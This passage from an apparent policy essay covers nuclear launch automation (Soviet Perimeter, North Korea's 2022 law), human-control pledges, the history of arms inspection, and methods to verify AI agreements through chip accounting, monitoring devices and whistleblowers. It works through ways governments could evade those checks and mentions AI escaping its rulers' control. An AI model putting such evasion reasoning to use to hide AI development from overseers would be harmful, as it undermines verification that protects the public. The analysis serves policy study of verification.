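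1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military's high command.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to officers on duty in an underground bunker.
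5. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

A coup alone would not have triggered Perimeter, because the system also required a nuclear explosion. People still made the final decision, but they were duty officers, who had a power that the leadership denied to far more senior commanders in normal times.

Soviet designers also considered leaving the officers out of the system. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles, told an American interviewer in 1993 that his colleagues had developed a fully automatic version but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Other former officials recalled a "dead hand" that never entered service, though it is unclear whether they all meant the automatic version. Several sources confirm that some form of the system was active.

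According to former officers, Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. That would explain why Moscow did not tell the Americans about it, even though a threat that the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter him. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel that he has to use his missiles before he loses them, but he can wait if he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies.

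Waiting can be valuable. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, felt that something was wrong. Although he put the odds of a real attack at about even, he reported a malfunction to his superiors.

The Soviet Perimeter system gave the leader more time to think by automating the decision to transfer his launch authority. A ban on all automation in nuclear retaliation would have removed that benefit along with the danger.

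### North Korea's law

North Korea made a similar threat in public. In September 2022, its parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. The same article provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. A year later, the parliament wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution.

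North Korea's 2022 law sets a much looser condition for retaliation than Perimeter does. The condition can be met while Kim is still alive and before any nuclear weapon has exploded. A conventional missile that hit a command bunker might be enough.

The law does not mention AI or sensors, so "automatically" may just mean that officers have standing orders. In that case, Kim has given some subordinates authority to decide when the condition applies, which a ruler afraid of a coup would normally avoid. If a machine decides, he has avoided that danger but accepted the risk that the machine will make a mistake. The law may also be partly a bluff.

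Either way, Kim had an obvious reason to publish it. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons, and a ruler who expects to be targeted wants his enemies to believe that killing him will not save them. Kim runs one of the world's most personalist regimes and had his uncle executed in 2013. Yet he claimed to keep all launch authority to himself while also threatening retaliation after his death, even though these two aims conflict.

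### Why insecure states are drawn to automation

Horowitz and his coauthors argue that the more a country doubts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more attractive automation will look. If it expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in the first hour, it may accept the risk of new accidents in order to survive. A country with submarines that an enemy cannot find has no reason to accept that risk, because it gains little from responding faster.

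Invented numbers can make the argument more precise. Let $s$ be the probability that an enemy launches a surprise strike during a crisis to kill the ruler, and let $f$ be the probability that a fully automatic retaliation system launches by mistake. Assume a mistaken launch is as bad for the ruler as a surprise strike, because the enemy will fire back.

With no system, the ruler's risk is $s$, the risk of a surprise strike. If the enemy knows about the automatic system, that risk falls by half, but the system adds the risk of a mistaken launch, $f$, so the total is roughly $0.5s+f$. A system with a human crew reduces the risk of a strike by only 40 percent, because the enemy may hope that the crew will refuse to launch. But the crew prevents nine out of ten mistaken launches, which makes the total risk $0.6s+0.1f$.

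| Risk of a surprise strike ($s$) | Fully automatic system is safest if $f$ is | System with a crew is safest if $f$ is | No system is safest if $f$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | below 0.01% | 0.01% to 0.4% | above 0.4% |
| 1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 4% | above 4% |
| 10% | below 1.1% | 1.1% to 40% | above 40% |

If an automatic launch system has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake, a ruler who faces a 0.1 percent risk of a surprise strike should do without it. A ruler who faces a 1 percent risk should add a human crew, and one who faces a 10 percent risk should leave the system fully automatic. The crew is the safest choice over a wide range of strike risks, which may help explain why Soviet generals kept one.

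In this argument, "insecure" refers to the arsenal, not the ruler's hold on power. A president with ten vulnerable missiles might badly want automatic retaliation even if he is popular, while a dictator with well-hidden submarines has little need for it even if he is unpopular. Fear of a coup has a less certain effect, because it can make a ruler want to replace officers with automated systems or make him distrust the people who program those systems.

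Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that navigates by itself, fits the argument. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defenses, which Russian leaders feared could make their other weapons useless. Chinese officials similarly worried that their warning systems would miss a sudden attack, while Americans generally worried more about false alarms. Horowitz and his coauthors link the Chinese fear to heavy investment in AI that helps officers identify an attack sooner.

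The United States has faced some of the same pressure. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which reviews the arguments over nuclear automation, quotes two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that their country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They were concerned about the time left to respond to an attack, a problem that does not depend on whether a country is a democracy.

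AI could also make arsenals less secure by helping an attacker find hidden missiles. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of a country's mobile launchers, and the chances are independent. The attacker would still have a 64 percent chance of missing at least one launcher if the country had 20, and a chance above 99 percent if it had 100. Since one surviving missile could destroy a city, even a good search may not make an attack worthwhile, but small arsenals have less protection than large ones.

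In 2019, Horowitz and his coauthors doubted that AI would make such attacks practical, especially against submarines. But they warned that a government might automate its launch procedures merely because it believed its weapons were vulnerable. AI has improved greatly since then, so more governments may now believe their weapons are vulnerable.

### What governments have promised

Four statements since 2022 bear on human control over nuclear weapons. None is legally binding.

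| Date | Who made it | Central wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima, Peru | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" |
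| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, as Scott Bessent described it | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" |

The three Western powers made the 2022 commitment in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The commitment is broad because the words "informing and executing" cover critical steps before and after a leader's decision. In May 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, the US official Paul Dean said Washington would welcome a pledge from China and Russia not to let AI make the decision.

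China joined the United States in such a statement six months later in Lima, but that statement was narrower. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information that leads to it. An AI could analyze satellite data, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a response without violating the Lima statement, as long as a person chose whether to follow its advice.

Mexico then took the subject to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* on December 1, 2025. The resolution demanded human control over the whole system of nuclear command, including its communications. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments would report on their policies voluntarily, and only as far as national security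 allowed.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, while about 64 percent of the other 184 member states did.

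France, Britain and the United States opposed a resolution that approvingly quotes their own promises. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the three objected because the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did.

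These objections were at least partly sincere. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but complained that the text did not address what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt's delegate was harsher on the nuclear powers, saying they had turned their backs on the text even after it had lost much of its ambition in negotiations.

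### Shenzhen and Moscow

The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of force than the Lima statement, but its wording is vaguer. In one interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. All three versions cover a nuclear launch, which is a major operation. But being "involved" in a decision is weaker than controlling it, since a technician who starts the software could count as involved.

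These are Bessent's words, so they are weaker evidence of what Beijing accepted than the Lima formula, which the General Assembly recorded as a Chinese and American affirmation. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but he did not mention weapons in the remarks published in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that ten days before the Shenzhen understanding became public, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That exchange could be more useful than the understanding if it led officials to agree on what human control requires.

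The General Assembly's resolution mentions declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain, and urges other states to make similar ones. Of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only Russia has not made one. Moscow may still want people to control its launches. By most accounts, Perimeter left that decision to people, and Russia may be withholding a promise it would keep anyway in order to get something for it later. But Russia is also at war with a neighbor, and may see some advantage in leaving its enemies unsure.

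### Warning, advice and time

A person can formally decide on a launch while relying entirely on a machine for the reasons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers operating Patriot air defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The soldiers had the final say on whether to fire, but they trusted a radar system that had misidentified the aircraft. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment despite evidence against it.

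Nuclear warning is especially vulnerable to this bias because nobody has data on what a real surprise attack looks like. A system might work well through twenty years of peace, and its users might come to trust it without ever having seen it handle an attack. Mennesson and Harjani add that an enemy could secretly corrupt the training data so that the system ignored certain threats.

A leader's interpretation of an alarm should also depend on how likely he thought an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a crisis has convinced the leader that the chance is one in a thousand, he should consider the same alarm about 91 percent likely to be real.

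Around 1980, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer program called VRYAN that was supposed to warn when the United States was close to decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, so the program's assessments increased those fears. In 1983, Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher alert because it suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Autocrats are particularly exposed to this problem because their officials have strong reasons to tell them what they expect to hear. Human control over nuclear launch is a weak safeguard if the ruler in control is frightened and relies on a computer program whose data his own staff have distorted.

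Time pressure makes the problem worse. Suppose a missile from a nearby submarine will hit the capital in 12 minutes. If detection takes two minutes, checking the warning and reaching the ruler takes four, and sending out an order takes three, he has three minutes to decide. If an AI cut the time for checking the warning and reaching him to one minute, he would have six minutes to decide, but less information from sources other than the AI. None of the four statements specifies how much time, or how much independent information, a person needs to be in control.

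A state that controls the decision to launch may also be unable to control the weapon afterward. At its reported top speed, a Poseidon torpedo would need more than two days to travel from the Barents Sea to New York. If Moscow could not recall it, the torpedo could destroy the city even after the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz and his coauthors found no evidence that Poseidon chooses its own targets. An American delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Russia had tested the weapon during the committee's fall 2025 session.

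The promises also include no way to verify compliance. Software is easy to change and hard to show to outsiders, so even a willing government would struggle to prove it had no automatic launch system.

### Whether the promise shows an interest in survival

The Lima statement is consistent with premise 6 but is weak evidence for it, because it required so little of either government. Neither had publicly proposed to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and neither had to dismantle anything. The General Assembly asked for somewhat more when it called for published policies and for control over the whole command system, and every nuclear-armed state withheld its support. The nuclear powers therefore agree on human control roughly to the extent that it requires no concessions from them.

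Regime type explains their votes poorly. Russia and North Korea voted the same way as the United States, Britain, France and Israel, while China abstained alongside India. Neither elected leaders nor autocrats want a machine to start a nuclear war, so a shared promise to prevent this is weak evidence of any motive specific to autocrats.

Perimeter is better evidence of what an authoritarian government wants when it isn't trying to impress other states. The Soviet leadership kept people in the system even though its secrecy meant they could not improve the country's reputation abroad, and it accepted some risk that the crew would refuse to retaliate. If Surikov's account is right, the country's top general rejected a fully automatic version. But he may have feared a malfunction more than a rival power center, and the Soviet Union of the 1980s was an institutionalized regime in which generals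 could argue over such a proposal. Kim, by contrast, whom nobody can easily contradict, chose to threaten automatic retaliation.

Even so, a promise that is easy to make can be useful. An officer in Washington or Beijing who proposes an automatic launch system now has to explain why his president should break a public commitment. But the promise is most likely to last among governments confident that their weapons and leaders would survive an attack, and those governments need it least.

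A country that wants a rival to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons has a reason not to threaten the rival's leaders and command posts. South Korea's threat to kill Kim Jong Un, for example, gives him a reason to arrange for retaliation that does not depend on his being alive to order it. But South Korea would find it hard to drop the threat, which may help deter him from attacking.

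## Why authoritarian states resist inspection, and what AI agreements could verify

Governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches without offering any way to check. A limit on AI development that no one could check would be worth little, because a ruler who doubts that his rival is holding back has a reason to race. According to premise 7, rulers who want limits will accept the checks that make limits work. The most informative checks are forms of intrusive verification, which gives outsiders access to sites, machines, records or staff inside a country. But a ruler may distrust inspectors, as he distrusts his generals, and refuse them that access.

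### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to limit their weapons partly because inspection can expose them to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its radar, fuel and gates are. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side attack, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a complying state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect.

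In their model, one state might secretly build a new weapon while another watches. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, an agreement deters cheating if

$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\geq\;\lambda G-k$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance of detecting a secret program in a given period, and $\lambda$ is the chance that the program succeeds in that period. $S$ is the total amount the two states save from an agreement, $G$ is the cheater's gain from the finished weapon, and $k$ is the program's cost. If $S$ is 10, $G$ is 40, $k$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 10 percent, $\tau$ must be at least 22 percent. If $G$ is 80 instead, the minimum rises to 67 percent.

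There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which the watching state would do better to use what it has learned and attack than to keep the agreement. If that maximum gives a 50 percent chance of detection, the two states can agree to limit the first weapon but not the second. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, there would be no maximum, and the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

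The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, and for sites that contain other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to face a worse trade-off than open ones, because in an open state a free press has already published much of what an inspector would find. They mention facilities involved in internal regime security.

### What inspectors could tell a ruler's enemies at home

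Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein, who feared a coup, continued to obstruct UN inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam's fear for his own safety. The inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs, also protected him.

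Saddam's fear was reasonable because the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites of this kind.

American officials generally took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam was hiding weapons. They had some reason to, since he had deceived inspectors for years, and they had learned about parts of his programs only when one of his sons-in-law defected. But they were wrong, and the United States invaded in 2003. A ruler who refuses inspectors may be cheating, or he may be complying and afraid of a coup.

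Inspectors can endanger a ruler even if they are not spies. Suppose they count the chips in an interior ministry's data center and find half the number the ministry paid for. The ruler's colleagues would learn that someone close to him had stolen the money, and his opponents would learn that the surveillance system was weaker than they had thought. Either discovery could help someone plan a coup or a revolt, though neither would help a foreign army much.

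### Four decades of Soviet refusals

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. Soviet scientists were secretly building a bomb, which they tested in 1949, so Moscow had a nuclear program to hide as well as ordinary military secrets.

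In 1955, the Soviet Union also rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that the two sides fly over each other's territory, calling it a plan for spying. Yet in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important secrets to protect.

The longest argument was over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963, it was asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. If a country had 50 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance.

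A paper prepared for the US arms control agency that year concluded that the Soviets mainly feared revealing military targets. It also described a "fundamental objection" among Soviet leaders to an authority on their territory that they did not directly control. This objection closely resembles premise 2, but here the distrust of rival power centers hindered arms control.

The two sides gave up on inspections and in August 1963 signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Satellites later made further agreements possible without inspectors. The first major limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, applied mainly to launchers, which satellites could count, rather than to the missiles themselves.

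For most of the Cold War, contrary to premise 7, Soviet leaders mainly accepted limits that other countries could check from outside.

### What changed in 1986 and 1987

In September 1986, the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed in Stockholm to announce large military exercises in Europe and to admit inspectors on demand. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further. It eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles and let inspectors from each country watch the gates of a missile factory in the other.

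The change came partly because negotiators had found a less revealing way to inspect. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit secret American factories. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. The final treaty allowed each side to station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile whose first stage looked identical to that of a banned one. American engineers designed a scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's container, which distinguished the two missiles without revealing the permitted one's technical details.

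Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they were protecting by refusing inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were, "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him and sent him to discuss inspections with the Americans. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that the opposition to inspections had largely been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

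Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, had a further reason to want inspections, because they would help him oversee the arms industry and an army whose generals he wanted to control. Saddam had reason to resist them, because inspectors in Iraq needed to examine the men who protected him. Fear of rivals at home can therefore make a ruler either resist inspection or welcome it, depending on whose secrets the inspectors would reveal.

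New leadership probably mattered too. Vaynman (2026), in a book on arms control between adversaries, argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible by making a rival's intentions uncertain. A state that had expected its rival to deceive it may then risk an agreement, but with intensive verification. If she is right, the best time to propose AI inspections to an authoritarian state may be soon after a new leader takes over.

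Gorbachev's example might also discourage a future autocrat from accepting inspections. In August 1991, Gorbachev's defense minister and the head of the KGB tried to overthrow him, and Akhromeyev offered the plotters his help. Arms inspections were at most a small part of their grievances, but a ruler who fears his generals may still blame the inspections for the coup attempt.

### Refusals in Beijing, Washington and London

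China's record is also mixed. During the final talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, China wanted to make it hard for other states to order an inspection. It eventually accepted a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, four more than a simple majority. Like the United States, China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. But it has admitted many international inspectors to its declared chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

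China was less willing to let outsiders investigate the origins of Covid-19. A team led by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan in early 2021 but struggled to get raw data on early cases. That July, China rejected a plan for a second phase that included laboratory audits. The danger for the Party was that investigators would find an official failure, which could embarrass it at home even if it revealed nothing of military use. An investigation of an AI accident would carry a similar danger.

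Democracies refuse inspections too. Governments spent more than six years drafting a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that the inspections would endanger national security and companies' secrets and would be unlikely to catch cheats. It had also opposed stronger monitoring a decade earlier, mainly to protect its own research on defending against germ weapons, even though the Soviet Union had just been caught running an enormous secret program.

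In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would show how few supplies it had. Its navy minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried partly that France, a friendly country that relied on Britain's promise of help against Germany, might lose confidence in that promise.

Like the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain feared that inspections would expose their military and commercial secrets. The reason to expect more resistance from autocrats is that they also have to worry about inspectors helping their own guards kill them, a danger elected leaders rarely face.

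### Ways to check an AI agreement

AI models are easy to copy and hide, but training the most powerful ones takes thousands of specialized chips. Most proposals for verification therefore focus on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into confirming that operators are using their declared chips as they claim and confirming that nobody has large numbers of undeclared chips.

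| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and energy records | Large data centers and unusual power use, but not what the chips are doing | Little beyond what foreign satellites already see, unless energy records cover military sites | Usable now, but only as a supplement |
| Chip accounting | Chips that have gone missing or moved without permission | How many chips each company and agency has, and where | Can begin now for new chips; older ones are harder to trace |
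| Devices that record computing work | Computing that does not match what the operator declared | Anything from power use to models and data, depending on the device | Mostly still needs research and testing |
| Data-center inspection | Undeclared machines, tampering and chips that should be off | The building's layout, equipment, staff and security | Can begin as soon as a government grants access |
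| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever staff reveal, deliberately or by accident | Can begin soon, but nobody knows how reliable it would be |

Satellites were enough for counting missile silos, but they would be less useful for finding AI data centers. A government could put a data center underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory, or spread the work over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centers.

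Chip accounting would track chips from the factory until their destruction. Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If an operator has diverted 1 percent of its registered chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. But sampling would not detect chips that never entered the register, so inspectors would also have to watch the factories. China, which is building its own chip industry, would have to open some of its most closely guarded factories.

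#### Recording what the chips do

Some devices would be built into the chip. They could sign a record of each job, showing which code and data the chip had used. This would give inspectors the most complete information, but hackers have often broken the security features of existing chips. A government would also have to trust whoever designed and made the devices. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

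Other devices would sit outside the chips. Power meters could show whether a data center was doing more work than its operator had declared. Taps on the cables could record a sample of the data passing between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on the link between a data center's computers and the outside world that both sides could later use to check the operator's claims. Such a tap would record less than devices attached to every chip, but engineers would have far fewer devices to install and protect.

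Inspectors can also check a sample of the work by repeating it:

1. The operator regularly saves the state of its model during training and commits to a record that it cannot secretly change.
2. The inspectors choose a few segments of the record at random.
3. A separate group of computers, which both sides guard, runs those segments again.
4. If the results match, the computers report only that the operator has passed.

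The operator controls what leaves the room, while the inspectors make sure nobody tampers with the machines. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system of this kind that would also wipe the computers' memory and repeat the work on several types of hardware. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Like the missile scanner, these tools would weaken the trade-off because they would let inspectors check one fact and learn little else.

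However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), both proof of training and tamper-proof monitoring processors still need research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade most technical checks until engineers make substantial progress on them.

If governments don't trust the devices, they can fall back on cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the last resort, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would reveal no models or data, but the owner would lose all income from the chips.

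#### Checks that come with a switch

Some proposed devices could stop a violation as well as detect it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes mechanisms that would let its executive council disable chips remotely if the council could not verify compliance. Other designs would allow a large training run to start only after every party had approved it.

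A remote switch would let a foreign council shut down the ruler's surveillance and armed drones, a power he would hesitate to give his own officers. As a safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest either requiring several parties to approve any shutdown or letting the inspectors see which chips are running without being able to stop them. An autocrat is much more likely to accept the second.

#### People who could talk

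Whistleblowers can report violations without new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 98 percent, compared with 33 percent if only 20 people know. But AI is taking over more of the work of building AI, so fewer people may need to know about a violation.

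Protecting whistleblowers from a police state, which may have access to their phones, computers and homes, would be difficult. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspectors, where everyone would stay for the same length of time so that the police could not tell who had reported something. Governments could also offer whistleblowers asylum, but a person with parents and children in the country might still say nothing. If fear reduced each person's chance of reporting a violation from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, there would be only an 18 percent chance of a report even if 200 people knew about it.

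A ruler is likely to object to this method more than to any device. It would let his subjects talk to foreigners in private in his own capital, and he could not be sure that they would talk only about AI.

### A data center used for training and surveillance

The physical overlap between civilian work, military work and repression is a particular problem for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states, which want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. Inspectors have to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a government has more to lose from inspection when those uses share the same buildings.

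Suppose an autocracy has signed a treaty that forbids training a model above a certain size without approval. One of its data centers has 20,000 chips. A company uses 12,000 of them to train a model, while the interior ministry uses the other 8,000 to recognize faces on street cameras and search the messages of officials and army officers. Inspectors need to know that the ministry's chips are not training a forbidden model, but the ruler needs to keep the ministry's targets secret, especially from the officers among them.

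An autocrat would probably accept satellite images of a data center and a meter on its main power line, because they show only the site's size and total activity. He might also let inspectors count the chips, although this would show his rivals how much surveillance he can run. None of these checks would reveal what the chips were doing.

He could accept having segments of training repeated on the company's side, as long as the computers reported only a pass or a failure. The company would worry about its trade secrets, but his own security would not depend on them. He would almost certainly refuse the same check on the ministry's side, because the sample could include an officer's messages. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect sensitive data, such as storing it for only a few days or letting its owner keep it. These would reduce the danger of a leak, but a ruler who remembered how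 the CIA used inspectors in Iraq might not take the risk.

A better solution would be to separate the two groups of chips and make the ministry's group unsuitable for training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chip that recognizes faces can work largely alone. The draft treaty limits the connections between chips for a similar purpose. Suppose the inspectors divide the ministry's 8,000 chips into groups of eight and limit each group's connection to one gigabit per second. Each group could still receive video from about 500 cameras, or 500,000 in total. But if training a large model requires each group to send one terabyte at every step, each exchange would take more than two hours, and 10,000 steps would take about two and a half years.

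This check reveals almost nothing about the people under surveillance. But engineers can weaken it by training models with fewer data exchanges. If the groups exchanged data only once every 100 steps, the transfers would take nine days in total, and the limit would no longer prevent much.

Power meters on the ministry's racks could serve as a partial backup check, since training usually keeps chips busier than processing camera footage at night does. If the meters were accurate to within 5 percent, the ministry could hide the work of about 400 chips. That might be tolerable in one building, but across 25 similar buildings the ministry could hide the work of 10,000 chips.

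The ruler might also object to the separation because he would want to move the company's 12,000 chips to surveillance during an uprising. The treaty could permit this if inspectors sealed the chips' connections first, but then he would have to tell foreigners that he was preparing for unrest, and perhaps wait for them to arrive. He might prefer to build more surveillance centers in advance and keep them permanently separate.

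He could therefore accept chip counts, limited connections, outside power meters and full checks on the company, while refusing to show inspectors the ministry's data or let them talk to its staff. Whether other governments should accept this depends on how well the limits on connections work. If a ministry could still train a forbidden model despite those limits, every government would have a reason to label its most secret AI projects "internal security".

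### Enforcing a treaty inside China

International inspectors could not watch every company every day, so a treaty would also rely on national regulators. Some proposals call for regulators that are independent of politicians. China has no such regulators, because its agencies answer to the Party. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulation. They had the power to restrain a large company, but they could not use it against the Party's leaders.

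Lack of independence would matter less if the company were cheating against Beijing's wishes. Local officials would then be the greater danger, because they benefit when companies in their area grow. They might warn a laboratory about an inspection or let it report one large training run as several small ones. When Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in some industrial areas underreported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved after the central government bypassed local officials by sending its own inspection teams.

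An AI treaty could use the same method. Central teams with authority over provincial officials would inspect data centers and share their results with international inspectors. Beijing might welcome some foreign help, because foreign inspectors would have no careers to protect in the province and could report what local officials had hidden. Gorbachev had a similar interest in exposing his generals. China already has some experience with such arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its civilian nuclear sites alongside Chinese authorities, although China chooses which sites to offer.

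If the central government itself decided to cheat, its regulators would help hide the violation. Foreign governments would need to know whether a forbidden training run was a company's crime or state policy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, since they should normally discover them first. If foreign inspectors found a violation that Beijing had not reported, they could treat its silence as a sign that it was involved. That inference would be fairer for a run using 50,000 chips in a well-known data center than for one that a province had worked hard to conceal.

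A treaty with China would therefore need some checks that do not depend on anyone in Beijing. Satellites, foreign intelligence and records from chip factories abroad could provide them. But as China makes more of its own chips, foreign records will cover a smaller share of its computing power, and it will become more important for inspectors to enter Chinese factories.

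## Presenting loss of control to authoritarian governments as a threat to their rule

An autocrat who distrusts inspectors might still accept limits on AI if he came to fear his own AI more than he fears foreigners. One proposal is to tell rulers directly that AI beyond human control would end their power. A ruler who ignores appeals for humanity's sake might listen to this, because he already spends much of his time guarding against rivals. In the game between two rulers, the message is meant to raise $d$, the loss a ruler expects if his own AI escapes control.

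### What Musk reportedly told Chinese officials

The best-known attempt to persuade an authoritarian government that losing control of AI would threaten its rule is Elon Musk's, which Max Tegmark described in a CNBC interview reposted by Newsio. Musk told Tegmark that at a "high level meeting" in early 2023, he had warned Chinese officials that if anyone built AGI, China would "not be controlled by the Communist Party, but by the super intelligence". According to Tegmark, the officials reacted very strongly, some had never thought about this before, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

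Musk has confirmed part of the story. Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* reports that Musk gave senior leaders the warning during a visit in May 2023. In Chowdhury's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders*, Musk claims less about its effect, saying only "I think that did resonate". CNBC asked China's foreign ministry and Tesla about the story and printed no reply from either. The claim that the officials were shaken therefore rests on Musk's impression of them, which Tegmark passed on more than a year later.

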